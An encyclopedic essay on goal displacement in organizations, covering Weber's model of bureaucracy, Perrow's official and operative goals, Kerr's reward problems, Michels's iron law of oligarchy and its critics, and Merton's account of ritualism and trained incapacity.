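# Goal displacement in bureaucracies and the origins of the reverse adaptation idea

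## Means, ends and the organizations that confuse them

Goal displacement occurs when a rule or procedure that people adopt as a means becomes an end in itself. The sociologist Robert Merton described it under that name in a 1940 essay on how bureaucracy affects the people who work in it. Reverse adaptation, a related idea from the study of technology, occurs when people adjust their ends to match the character of the means they have. The political theorist Langdon Winner named it in 1977.

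Two other writers matter to the history of both ideas. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, argued in 1911 that every large organization, however democratic its aims, comes to be ruled by a few. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. In 1954 Jacques Ellul, a French historian and social theorist, published a book about what he called technique, meaning all methods, organizational as well as mechanical, that people rationally design for efficiency.

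### Means and ends

A means is what people do or use, and an end is the purpose they do it or use it for. Suppose a woman walks every morning for her health. The walk is the means and health is the end. If asked what is good about walking, she will point to health. If asked what is good about health, she may name something that health makes possible, or she may reply that being healthy just is a good way to be. Philosophers use chains of questions like this one, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), to separate two kinds of value. If one thing is good because of a second, and the second because of a third, the questions must stop at something good for its own sake. That last thing has terminal value, which philosophers more often call intrinsic value, while things that are good as ways of getting something else have instrumental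 value.

Philosophers mostly ask where the chain of means and ends ought to stop. A sociologist of organizations only needs to ask where it does stop for a given group of people. If the woman grows so attached to her walk that she goes out with a fever, the walk has acquired terminal value for her, whatever it is really worth. This shift isn't always bad. Many people start walking on a doctor's advice and are better off for coming to love it. It becomes a problem when the walk no longer serves her health and she keeps walking anyway.

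Any end can be seen as a means to some further end, as the American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out in his article on goals in *Organizations*, the encyclopedia survey by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. An observer can therefore start at whichever point in the chain suits the study. Perrow's example was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that fought polio and later turned to a variety of other diseases. From one point of view this was goal succession, an organization's adoption of a new goal after its old one is achieved or becomes unreachable. But if the goal all along was research on disease, keeping the organization alive or, as Michels would have suspected, keeping the top executives in positions of prestige, then only the means changed. Anyone who accuses an organization of mistaking a means for an end therefore has to identify the end first and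 give evidence for it.

### Weber's model of bureaucracy

The standard picture of the large modern organization comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose wife Marianne published it in *Economy and Society* after his death. It is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that combines a thing's characteristic features in their pure form. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser 2021) describes its core as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants. Weber drew mainly on government offices, but he thought the same form had taken hold in churches, party organizations and large capitalist firms.

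Weber's *Economy and Society* (1968 English translation) lists the features of bureaucracy in roughly this order. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility defined by laws or regulations. Offices form a hierarchy in which the higher supervise the lower, and citizens can appeal a decision to a higher office. Officials work from written documents, the "files", and keep official money and business apart from their own. They need specialized training, give the job their full working capacity, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. They are appointed by a superior rather than elected. They normally hold the post for life, expect to be promoted, and receive a fixed salary and a pension.

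Weber's official earns a salary based on rank and perhaps length of service, not on the amount of work done. Superiors control the official through rules, training and the prospect of a career. Almost nothing in the model depends on measuring output, so when Merton later criticized Weber's bureaucracy, he focused on rules as the means, with little attention to numbers.

Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because of its "purely technical superiority over any other form of organization", which he compared to the superiority of machines over hand production. One alternative was administration by notables, men of standing who ran public business as an unpaid sideline. They worked slowly and without much uniformity, which caused delays for the public. Another was administration by committee, where conflicting interests had to compromise, which caused friction. Trained, salaried officials were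 more precise, faster and more consistent over time than either, and often cost less for complicated tasks. A capitalist market economy needed these qualities from the state. Above all, it needed calculable rules, so that a firm could predict how an office would decide regardless of who was asking.

Weber compared ways to carry out a task without judging whether the task was worth doing. As Peter Blau noted in the same encyclopedia survey, it is also unclear whether Weber meant to describe existing organizations or to set out what an efficient one should look like. Weber knew of at least one drawback. He conceded in a parenthesis that the bureaucratic apparatus creates "certain definite impediments" to handling each case in a manner suited to it, but set the matter aside as not belonging in that context. Merton (1957) took it up again in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, where he reprinted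 his 1940 essay. He complained that Weber attended almost exclusively to what bureaucracy attains, and asked about its limits.

### Why organizations need sub-goals

Means become separated from ends partly because large organizations face such large tasks. Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, argued in 1947 that no single person can weigh all the alternatives that a large organization faces. As Blau summarizes the theory, the hierarchy gives each official a predetermined end, so the official only has to choose how to reach it, which one person can manage.

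Suppose a health ministry wants fewer children to die of measles. One of its departments sets out to vaccinate them, a district office opens clinics to give the vaccine, and a clerk orders the vaccine and logs the refrigerator's temperature to keep the clinics running. Each goal in this series is an end for the people below it and a means for the people above. *Administrative behavior, theory of*, TheorizeIt's summary of Simon's theory, adds that activities can only be evaluated against the goals above them, and quotes the sociologist W. Richard Scott, who called a hierarchy "a congealed set of means-ends chains".

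Blau reconstructs the logic of Weber's model as a series of solutions, each of which creates a new problem. Complex work requires specialists, and coordinating them requires a hierarchy and an administrative staff. Superiors who supervise every decision waste time and cause resentment, so the organization writes general rules and saves direct supervision for unusual cases. Strong feelings and personal bias could still distort how the rules are applied, so officials are expected to be impersonal. Because impersonal discipline may alienate the staff, the organization offers them secure careers.

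Organizations use measures to manage results, much as they use rules to manage conduct. The head of a department cannot visit every clinic but can read figures on all of them.

The arrangement saves attention, but it also makes failures harder to notice. The clerk with the refrigerator log has no need to think about measles and would see little of it from the desk. If parents stop coming to the clinic, the log may be as neat as ever. Someone higher up would have to notice that it no longer has much to do with vaccinated children, but the hierarchy exists partly so that people higher up need not read logs. Offices also last, and in another English version of *Bureaucracy* (1921), Weber remarks that an office tends to continue with a new incumbent even after fulfilling its task.

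None of this makes sub-goals or rules a mistake. Perrow thought that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees felt free to discard the rules and act on their own partial view of the organization's goals. He also doubted that means and ends ever form as tidy a chain as Simon's picture implies, since a single hierarchy assumes that all behavior in an organization fits together. Perrow preferred to assume that organizations pursue several goals, some of which conflict, and that people may attend to them one after another. If he was right, some of the mismatch between means and ends was there from the start, and not every instance of it is decay from an earlier time when everyone served the purpose.

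### Official and operative goals

In a 1961 paper in the *American Sociological Review*, which used voluntary general hospitals as its main illustration, Perrow complained that social scientists had made few studies of the goals of large organizations. He distinguished official goals from operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes an organization gives in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends its members actually seek through their operating policies, whatever the charter may say.

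Official goals tend to be vague, which is useful. A university can declare that it wants to be "the school of first choice", an example in OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements*, without offending anyone or committing itself to anything. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, applies the distinction between official and operative goals to politics. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is an official goal. To state an operative goal, a candidate would have to say where the money will come from and which other goals must give way. This loses votes, so most candidates keep to official goals until after the election.

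Perrow's later study of one general hospital shows how far an organization's policies can diverge from its official goals. Control of the hospital passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators, as technology and patients' demands changed. The official goals, as measured by the hospital's statements, changed only gradually, but its effective policies changed a good deal, and the annual reports did not show most of these changes. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients towards serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, did more research relative to teaching, and started programs that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided.

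A gap between an organization's official goals and its operative ones is not always a betrayal. A charter's commitment to good care does not determine how to divide a budget between research and teaching, so somebody has to supply operative goals, and reasonable people might choose different ones. But if the operative goal is simply whatever the organization's policies bring about, no organization can fail to pursue its goals, and the idea of displacement no longer applies to any case. To be useful, the operative goal has to be something that guides people's decisions, and the evidence for it has to include more than the outcome.

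### Metrics, targets and proxies

Suppose the woman who walks for her health buys a step counter. The number on its screen is a metric, a measured quantity. If her employer offers a discount on health insurance for ten thousand steps a day, the number is also a target, a metric that someone earns a reward for reaching. It is a proxy too, a metric that stands in for something harder to measure, because neither she nor her employer cares about steps as such. Before the discount, the number was a proxy but not a target, and she had no reason to walk just to raise it.

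Kerr describes a similar case in the group health claims division of a large American insurance company, which wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. Accuracy is hard to observe, so the firm counted returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained loudly while overpaid ones tended to keep quiet, so this measure mainly caught underpayments. The firm also had a standard for the percentage of claims paid within two days of receipt, and writing to a physician to ask which of two operations had taken place would have made that standard harder to meet. New employees in more than one section soon learned an informal norm: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

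The pay system made matters worse. An outstanding employee got a raise of 5 percent, an above-average one 4 percent, and one guilty of gross negligence 3 percent, so handling claims carefully earned little extra. But an employee lost the whole raise after three absences or late arrivals in six months, and the firm got good attendance. Kerr offers the case as an illustration and gives no figure for the overpayments, so it cannot show how common or costly such failures are. It does show how pay rules can draw effort away from careful work even when no one is stupid or dishonest.

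Rules can change what people do without changing their values. The claims staff need not have believed that paying doubtful claims was good in itself. They wanted their raises and an easy life, and the rules made paying the convenient choice. Kerr nevertheless uses the term "goal displacement" for such cases, including that of students who pursue grades at the expense of knowledge. The term fits these cases badly by Merton's definition. A student who wants high marks because graduate schools ask for them still treats the marks as a means, though to the student's own end rather than the university's. A student who would be miserable over a B that nobody will ever see is closer to what Merton had in mind. The difference matters, but the two students may look identical from outside.

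Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Merton and Winner were concerned with changes in people's purposes rather than in measures, and it is an open question how often the two occur together.

It is also unclear whether Winner took the idea of reverse adaptation from Merton. Michels's influence on Merton is documented. Perrow names Merton among the sociologists who acknowledged the importance of Michels's observations, and Blau finds the notion of goal displacement already implicit in Michels. Reverse adaptation sounds much like Merton's process on a larger scale, but that similarity is weak evidence that Winner got it from him. Merton himself called the process "familiar" and listed several earlier versions of it, so Winner, writing in 1977, could have met it in many places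 or worked it out independently by thinking about machines.

Institutions now also use scores, grades and rankings generated by AI systems to make decisions, such as which applicants to interview. Such a score is nearly always a proxy for what the institution wants to measure, and it quickly becomes a target for the people it ranks. The staff who act on it may know less about how it relates to the institution's purpose than Kerr's claims staff knew about complaint letters. Under Goodhart's law, the score should lose its meaning as people learn to raise it. Merton's account suggests that staff may come to treat a high score as the purpose of their work. Winner's suggests that the institution may revise its idea of a good applicant until it matches what the system can score. Testing each of these predictions requires different evidence.

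## Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

Blau's view that goal displacement was already implicit in Michels rests on one book, *Political Parties*, which appeared in German in 1911. Michels asked why a small group of leaders ran even the socialist parties, which promised to make all of society democratic. He picked these parties because they seemed least likely to support his argument, whereas people expected a few notables to run a conservative party. He reasoned that if oligarchy, or rule by a few, appeared "in the very bosom of revolutionary parties", the tendency must exist in every human organization that pursues definite ends.

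Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Beetham (1981), in *Michels and his Critics*, suggests that the book gives a right-wing answer to a left-wing question. As a revolutionary, Michels wanted to know why the party had stopped working for revolution. By the time he wrote the book, he had turned to elite theory, which holds that a minority always rules, and he later supported Mussolini. His politics help explain why the book contains two arguments, one about who rules a party and the other about what the party is for, but they do not show that he was wrong.

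### The argument in six premises

The book is full of anecdotes and digressions, but its argument can be reduced to six premises. Michels sets out the first five in *Oligarchy*, a reprint of passages from the book. The sixth comes from a chapter on the conservative basis of organization.

1. Mass action needs organization. An isolated worker is defenceless against an employer, so organization is "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong".
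2. Organization needs delegation. Ten thousand people cannot meet regularly in one place, hear one speaker or settle every dispute together, so they leave the work to delegates and later to salaried officials.
3. Delegates gain skill, information and control of the party machinery. They learn about taxes and foreign policy, and how to phrase a motion or steer a committee, until ordinary members can no longer judge their work.
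4. Members become dependent and grateful. Most are glad that someone else looks after their affairs. They revere old leaders for past services and cannot think who would replace them.
5. Leaders defend their posts. People who have held an office for some time come to see it as their property. They threaten to resign when crossed, and they close ranks against newcomers.
6. The party's survival comes to govern its policy. A bold move might provoke the state into dissolving the party, and thousands of officials would lose their living, so caution grows along with the membership and the treasury.

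Michels summed up his conclusion in the famous sentence "Who says organization, says oligarchy." The German original is weaker and refers only to a tendency to oligarchy, as Drochon (2020) points out in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*. Michels thought the law would hold even without bad leaders, because its principal cause was what he called the "technical indispensability of leadership". Honest and unselfish people would still need experts, and the experts would end up in charge.

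In Michels's account, members control their leaders closely at first. He describes an early league of Italian farm workers whose chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election and written authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over the leadership. Some early English trade unions filled posts by rotation or by lot. These arrangements lasted only while the organizations were small and the duties simple. Once a delegate needed to know labor law and speak well in public, the members no longer wanted to leave the choice to chance.

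### The German Social Democrats

On the eve of the First World War the SPD had about a million members, and the trade unions had three times as many. Together they employed 4,010 officials, or about one for every thousand memberships. The American Trotskyist Shachtman (1934) took these numbers from the Bolshevik leader Grigory Zinoviev, who believed that these officials controlled the press, the relief funds and the election machinery. Zinoviev was looking for someone to blame for the party's collapse in the war, and the number of officials does not show who made the decisions. Drochon says the party had three million members in 1911, but that figure is closer to the unions' membership.

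Michels had evidence of how people joined this staff. From 1906 the party ran a school in Berlin for future officials of the party and the unions. Of the 141 students he counted in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 went back to manual work, often disappointed. Michels thought the school unintentionally widened the gulf between leaders and members. He also reported that local leaders in quite a few places took turns as delegates to the party congress. At the meeting that chose the delegate, one of these leaders would propose whoever was next in line, and the members rarely objected.

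*The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* (Nettl, 1965) confirms much of this picture. From 1904 the party enlarged its executive and appointed more officials at every level. By 1912, when it won 110 seats and became the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament, it had 574 youth commissions, 125 local children's commissions and a group of paid "workers' poets". It sometimes set up a commission before there was any activity to regulate. August Bebel, the party's leader, jokingly called the executive "your government", and no one objected.

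Nettl's account also shows that members were free to disagree. For most of the period the party's newspapers would print almost any opinion, though from 1911 they grew less willing to print the far left. At the 1913 congress Rosa Luxemburg, a leader of that left, spoke at length for a resolution on the mass strike. The executive seldom needed to silence anyone, because it manoeuvred behind the scenes to avoid defeat on important questions. This manoeuvring supports Michels's view that leaders were skilled at handling meetings, but the open disagreement is hard to reconcile with his picture of an adoring and passive membership.

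### Two theses in one law

The book contains two theses, though it is easy to read them as a single argument in which power goes to a few leaders who then betray the cause. The oligarchy thesis, which rests on the first five premises, is that a few people come to rule every large organization. The displacement thesis, which is the sixth premise, is that an organization built as a means to socialism becomes an end in itself and turns cautious. Only the displacement thesis describes goal displacement.

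Michels argued that the inner life of parties was becoming conservative, then asked separately whether their policy toward the outside world had to become conservative too. He admitted that it might not, since a few leaders could in principle concentrate power as a tactic, to strike the enemy harder when the moment came. He rejected this possibility for further reasons, most of which concern the party's size and situation.

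A mass party wants as many members and voters as possible, so it avoids arguments over principle that might drive away less committed supporters. It is also vulnerable to a much stronger state, and it has more to lose as it grows. By 1906 the German unions had about 16 million marks in their combined funds, which Michels thought useful for defence but of little use for attack, since hundreds of individual capitalists had more. Officials with families to support feared for their jobs, and people who had spent decades building a model organization loved it. Michels wrote that obedience, discretion and respect for rank came to matter more than what the party machine achieved. Merton later described something similar in officials who follow rules for their own sake.

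Among these reasons, only the officials' fear for their jobs has much to do with rule by a few. A party that decided everything by a vote of all its members would still want more voters and fear the police, and its members might love it just as much. Either thesis can therefore be true without the other.

The Bolshevik party was an oligarchy without goal displacement, since the small group of professional revolutionaries who ran it used it to make a revolution. Michels acknowledged this case in the 1925 edition and attributed the Bolsheviks' success to an elite of determined men rather than to a mass party. Weber had already objected to the claim that power is always conservative in a letter of December 1910, which Drochon discusses, and had mentioned the Jacobins of the French Revolution.

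Goal displacement without oligarchy is just as easy to imagine. Suppose a union decides everything in open meetings and has a large strike fund. Every year the members vote against striking because a strike would drain the fund, until hardly anyone remembers what the money was for. Preserving the fund has become an end in itself, even though no leader has taken power from the members.

### Was the SPD a case of displacement?

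Perrow's warning applies to Michels, who had to show what the party's goal was before saying that the party had lost sight of it. Revolution was certainly the SPD's official goal. Michels assumed that the workers wanted it too because, as Drochon argues, he had accepted Marx's view of the proletariat as the revolutionary class. Later critics think that ordinary members mostly wanted better living conditions. If so, leaders who talked of revolution and worked for reform were doing roughly what their members asked, and the party's operative goal had never been revolution. Michels's evidence about congresses and party schools would still bear on who ruled, but it could not show that anyone had displaced a goal.

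The party's support for the war in 1914 looks like better evidence, because socialists had long promised to oppose such a war. Michels argued that the party had become "an end-in-itself" and could no longer resist a determined state. But he made this argument after the war vote, in a chapter written specially for the English edition, according to the preface of *Political Parties* (1915). His earlier chapter already contained the general claim but did not say what the party would do in a war. Patriotism is another possible explanation. Nettl found that Bebel, who opposed nationalism in public, had privately developed a hatred of both the English and the Russians.

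Nettl also gives a different reason for the party's immobility. In imperial Germany the government did not depend on a majority in parliament, so no party could win power by winning elections. The SPD, which had been illegal from 1878 to 1890, could use its growing strength for little except further growth. It built a separate society of clubs, newspapers and schools. Its officials' jobs came to depend on keeping that society separate, so the officials sided with the orthodox Marxists against the revisionists, who wanted the party to work with the rest of society. Revolutionary language survived as a ritual that kept members loyal.

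On this account the SPD did displace its goal, but in a different direction from the one Michels described. He thought the party was becoming an ordinary constitutional opposition. Nettl thought its staff preferred isolation, which was comfortable and let them keep sounding radical. Both may be partly right, because the party was also being drawn into the routine business of the Reichstag by 1912. Neither account generalizes easily, because the German constitution kept the SPD from governing, and a party that could have governed would have faced different temptations.

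### Do a few always come to rule?

Critics have accepted the first premise, that political influence requires organization, more readily than the rest. Michels noted that the anarchists, who rejected fixed organization, had no regular leaders but almost no political influence. The critics' first objection concerns delegation. Michels agreed with the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau that a people rules only if it rules directly. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset objected that if any separation between leaders and followers negates democracy, then large democracies are impossible by definition, and no evidence about German socialists is needed to prove it.

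Weber objected that power works in both directions. His shoemaker has power over him by knowing how to make boots, but he also has power over the shoemaker by paying for them. Party members similarly have power over their leaders because they pay dues and vote. Michels could accept this but reply that the members' share of power shrinks as the party grows. The law would then be a claim about degree, and testing it would require a way to measure how oligarchic an organization is.

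In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), the American sociologist Darcy Leach argued that Michels never clearly defined oligarchy or said what evidence would count against his law. Full-time officials alone do not make an organization oligarchic, since members may have chosen them freely and may approve of what they do. Leach proposed that an organization is oligarchic when a minority holds entrenched, illegitimate power and generally gets its way even against the wishes of the majority.

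Michels's example of the Italian socialist deputies of 1906 meets this standard better than his 4,010 officials, who prove little. The deputies had repudiated a general strike that the party's rank and file supported, and 24 of the 27 resigned their seats over the disagreement. All but three won them back. But it was the voters of their districts who re-elected them, and those voters, like the party's members, had some claim to decide who should represent them.

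The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, a former North American printers' union that Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two internal parties competed for its offices, and members regularly voted incumbents out. The book traced this to conditions that weakened Michels's premises about leaders' skill and their defence of their posts. Printers often worked odd hours and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not control, where they could learn to organize and make speeches. An officer who lost an election could return to a well-paid and respected trade. Local unions were also older than the national one and guarded their independence.

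Lipset and his colleagues saw the printers as an exception that showed what conditions allow a union to escape oligarchy. They thought those conditions were rare, and they did not think they had refuted Michels. One union is enough to disprove a law without exceptions, but the case also supports Michels's account of why oligarchy happens, because the printers avoided it where members had political skills and leaders had less to lose. Leaders draw power from knowledge that members cannot check, whether it concerns parliamentary procedure or, today, a score from an AI system.

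Michels's premise about gratitude has weaker support. He was active in Marburg, a university town where artisans and independent craftsmen dominated the party's small membership. Many were printing workers who, Drochon reports, tended to defer to the educated men whose books they printed. Weber told Michels that industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant. Michels also relied on generalizations about the German character and the influence of the Prussian drill sergeant, which, if true, would make the premise less general. But the apathy he described also exists outside Germany. He estimated that only a tenth, or even a thirtieth, of a party's voters joined their local branch, and that far fewer went to meetings.

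In *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy* (1955), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner criticized the pessimism of writing on bureaucracy, including Michels's. He thought this pessimism created a metaphysical pathos, a mood that can make readers accept a theory whatever the evidence. He also argued that if leaders have to defeat democracy again and again, people must keep rebuilding it, so Michels had no good reason to call only the defeats a law. This second argument is stronger because it shows that Michels selected one half of a cycle. The charge of pessimism alone cannot show that a premise is false, since a gloomy theory may be correct.

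Michels also recognized resistance to oligarchy. He compared democratic movements to waves that always break on the same shoal and are always renewed, and he named two things that work against oligarchy: education, which teaches members to criticize their leaders, and competition between parties. The 1925 edition, published when he was moving toward fascism, omits this explicit list. Drochon builds on the earlier text and proposes that democracy is the continual challenge to whoever rules. This proposal keeps something valuable from the book but gives up the iron law. If challenges can make an organization more or less oligarchic, the interesting question is what makes them succeed.

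### Tests on the internet

Michels based his case for delegation partly on the limits of a meeting hall, though he doubted that better communications would remove the difficulty. Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, allow a test of that doubt because thousands of people can contribute without meeting or having a salaried staff. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). They found that as a wiki grew, it became less likely to gain new administrators, who have special powers over the site. The existing administrators did more of the administrative work and more often undid experienced contributors' changes.

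This is strong evidence for the oligarchy thesis, because Shaw and Hill followed many organizations as they grew instead of choosing one that fit the thesis. It also suggests that oligarchy does not require salaries or mass meetings. But their data cover only who held authority and how they used it, not whether other contributors objected, as Leach's definition would require, or whether administrators had stopped caring about good articles. The study therefore does not test the displacement thesis. Piotr Konieczny's 2009 case study of Wikipedia's policy on verifiability found instead that the iron law had no significant effect on the site. Both findings may be right, because Konieczny followed one rule on the largest wiki.

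Decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members vote on shared funds and software using digital tokens, are a more recent case. Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues examined 21 of them in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) and found that a small number of participants held much of the voting power. This resembles Michels's law but supports it only weakly, because members can usually buy tokens, so votes may be concentrated simply because money is. Michels wrote about organizations whose members start out equal and lose that equality through delegation.

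### Does the organization always turn cautious?

The sociologists Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman tested the displacement thesis more directly in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), a study of local union branches in northern California. Many of these branches had settled into handling the complaints of existing members and put little effort into recruiting new ones, as Michels would have expected. But some began to organize workers again and took up confrontational tactics, such as street protests, that established unions had mostly given up.

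Voss and Sherman found three conditions behind a full change. A political crisis in the branch had brought in new leaders. Some of the leaders had been activists in other movements and saw the decline of unions as a reason to do things differently. The national union also pushed for the change. An established, bureaucratic organization can therefore become radical again, which Michels's account gives little reason to expect. The comparison covers a limited number of branches in one region when American unions were in steep decline, so it does not show how often this happens.

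The national union's part in the change complicates the hope that more democracy would cure goal displacement. In these California branches, national officials used their authority to restore a purpose that the local organization had neglected. Michels thought the concentration of power and the loss of purpose went together in the SPD, but here concentrated power helped to reverse the loss.

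## Merton and the displacement of goals

Michels blamed a party's loss of purpose on its size and situation, and on officials who feared for their jobs. Merton thought even a conscientious official in a secure job could lose sight of an organization's purpose, because of the way organizations train people to follow rules.

Merton first described goal displacement briefly, in a paper about why people break rules. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) separates the goals that a culture teaches people to want, such as wealth, from the means it approves for reaching them. A group can stress either far more than the other. Where only the goal counts, people use whatever works. For example, football players secretly punch the other team's star, and some people cheat even at solitaire. At the opposite extreme, "activities originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves".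 People forget what the activities were for, follow the prescribed conduct almost obsessively, and distrust anything new. Merton gave the bureaucrat as an example in a single sentence, then returned to his main subject, fraud and crime.

Merton also listed five ways in which a person can respond to a society's goals and approved means. A conformist accepts both, a retreatist gives up both, and a rebel tries to replace both. An innovator, such as a swindler, keeps the goal but drops the approved means. A ritualist gives up the goal as out of reach but keeps obeying the rules, like a clerk who no longer expects promotion but still arrives at nine every morning. Unlike the ritualist, who has lost hope, the officials in Merton's 1940 essay, "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", need not have failed at anything.

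Merton notes in a footnote to the 1938 paper that ritualists may have a story explaining how their conduct still serves its purpose. He thought that ritual had gone furthest where nobody bothered with such a story. An official who can explain what a rule is for may therefore still follow it for its own sake, which makes ritualism harder to detect.

### From reliable conduct to rigid conduct

The argument of the 1940 essay has five steps.

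1. A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct. Officials must handle similar cases in similar ways, and colleagues must be able to predict what they will do.
2. To get this reliability, the organization instils a strong devotion to the rules. Merton thought discipline worked only if strong feelings supported it, including a sense of duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's own authority.
3. The devotion turns the rules into absolutes. Officials no longer think of them as serving some purpose.
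4. Officials then fail to adapt to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
5. As a result, the same features that make the organization efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

Merton thought organizations instill more devotion than the work strictly requires, as a margin of safety, much as engineers design a bridge to carry more than they expect it to bear. This emphasis on devotion leads officials to transfer it from the organization's aims to the details of the rules, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

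The comparison with a bridge explains why clerks might be too devoted, but not why their devotion moves from the aims to the rules, since a bridge that is stronger than necessary still carries traffic to the same place. One likely reason is that clerks deal with the rules every day and may hardly ever see the aims, because the hierarchy Simon described spares them from thinking about anything above their own task. Merton's own explanation is that rules come to have great symbolic importance for the people who live by them.

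Strict rules can be the best policy even if the fifth step is right and they regularly produce absurd results. Suppose an office handles 1,000 applications, 990 of them ordinary and 10 of a kind the rules did not foresee. Clerks who apply the rules strictly get only those 10 wrong. Clerks who use their own judgment might get 8 of the 10 right, but if they also mishandle 3 percent of the ordinary cases, through haste or favoritism, they make about 32 mistakes. Using judgment would produce fewer mistakes only if they mishandled fewer than about 8 in every 1,000 ordinary cases. A newspaper report of the 10 failures would therefore not show that anything was wrong with the office.

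As a third choice, the office could tell clerks to apply the rules strictly but pass anything odd to a supervisor, and so get nearly all 1,000 right. Weber's model, as Blau reconstructs it, is supposed to work this way. It depends on clerks who notice that a case is odd and think the oddity matters. Clerks who treat the rules as absolute have no reason to pass anything up, because by their standards they have already decided the case correctly.

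### Careers, colleagues and sacred rules

Merton found several causes of this strong devotion to rules in the structure of the bureaucracy, the first being the career. The promotions, secure salaries and pensions of Weber's model are meant to reward disciplined conduct, and Merton thought that officials largely adapt their "thoughts, feelings and actions" to the prospect of such a career. This makes them too concerned with the regulations, and therefore timid and conservative. An official who will be promoted in three years anyway has little to gain from a bold decision and something to lose if it goes wrong.

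The second cause is solidarity. Officials who rise by seniority hardly compete with one another, so they feel that they share a common fate and may defend their position together instead of helping the public or the elected politicians above them. Merton cites a report by President Lowell that officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior may withhold information so that the superior makes mistakes and takes the blame. If the superior tries to control everything, they may send more documents for signature than anyone could sign, let alone read.

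Merton attributed this partly to self-interest, but he thought it was perhaps more important that officials take pride in their craft and resist changes that outsiders impose on it. He found the same pride among pickpockets, who enjoy mastering theft from the left front trouser pocket even though it is harder and riskier. No organization trained the pickpockets to love their technique. People can become attached to a skilled way of doing things without any margin of safety in their discipline, so Merton's third step may happen even in workplaces that do not demand much obedience.

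The third cause is that rules can become nearly sacred. An office adopts a procedure for a technical reason, such as requiring two signatures on each payment to prevent theft. Over the years the right to sign becomes a mark of rank, and officials come to see the procedure as morally proper. Merton called this sanctification, the reverse of the process by which religious customs lose their sacred character. Officials would then be indignant at a proposal to replace the second signature with a check that prevented more theft.

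Merton also blamed the norm of impersonality for much of the friction between officials and the public. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange in London, unemployed men collecting insurance payments complained of harsh and superior clerks. Officials sort people into categories, while each client is convinced that his own case is special. Unlike customers of a private firm, dissatisfied citizens usually cannot take their business elsewhere. This suggests that rigid rules should last longer where clients cannot leave, but Merton offered the point as a reason for conflict and did not compare public offices with private ones.

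Goals may also be displaced as an organization ages. In his article for Blau and colleagues, Perrow reports an argument by William Starbuck that people in young organizations tend to be strongly committed to the goal. Later they also find satisfaction in the company of their colleagues, and they care less about the goal and about changes to it. This would produce displacement even in an organization with few rules, but the pleasure of belonging, rather than adherence to rules, would replace the goal.

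### The pilot at Little America

Merton called the extreme product of this process the bureaucratic virtuoso, an official who never forgets a rule and so cannot help many of his clients. He illustrated this with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole.

Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Byrd's expedition took him out of the country, but he sailed on a ship flying the American flag and worked at Little America, the American expedition's Antarctic base, in a region to which the United States had a claim through exploration and occupation. The Department of Labor nevertheless held that he had not met the residence condition. The bureau of naturalization explained that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because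 doing so would intrude on international questions outside its authority.

The case fits Merton's fourth step well, because applying the residence rule literally defeated its likely purpose. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted applicants to show that they had settled in the country and were attached to it, and was not thinking of men who left to explore Antarctica for the United States.

It is less clear that the case also illustrates the third step. The bureau's explanation is reasonable, because a naturalization office should not settle territorial claims while processing an application. An official who fully understood the rule's purpose might still have thought that only Congress or the State Department could make an exception. The weak point is that the bureau answered a larger question than it had to. It could have asked whether service with an American expedition interrupts a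 person's residence at all, which does not depend on who owns the ice, though the law may not have allowed that reading. Displacement is a claim about officials' attitudes, and the report that Merton quotes gives only the ruling and the official explanation.

### Trained incapacity

Merton turned from the merits of bureaucracy to its defects with the term "trained incapacity", which he borrowed from the American economist Thorstein Veblen. In 2003 the sociologist Robert Stallings challenged anyone to find the phrase in Veblen's published works. Wais shows in *Trained Incapacity* that it appears in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914), in a passage about businessmen. Veblen thought that they worked at cross purposes with the rest of industry partly because their training, which taught them to see only what concerned money, left them unable to "appreciate the large and general requirements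 of the industrial situation".

The American critic Kenneth Burke took up the phrase in 1935 and extended it from businessmen to everyone. Wais reports that Burke defined it as the state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". Merton used nearly the same words, speaking of abilities that function as "inadequacies or blind spots", and repeated Burke's example, in which a farmer teaches chickens that a bell means food and they come running when he rings it to gather them for slaughter. Merton seems to have taken Veblen's idea largely from Burke.

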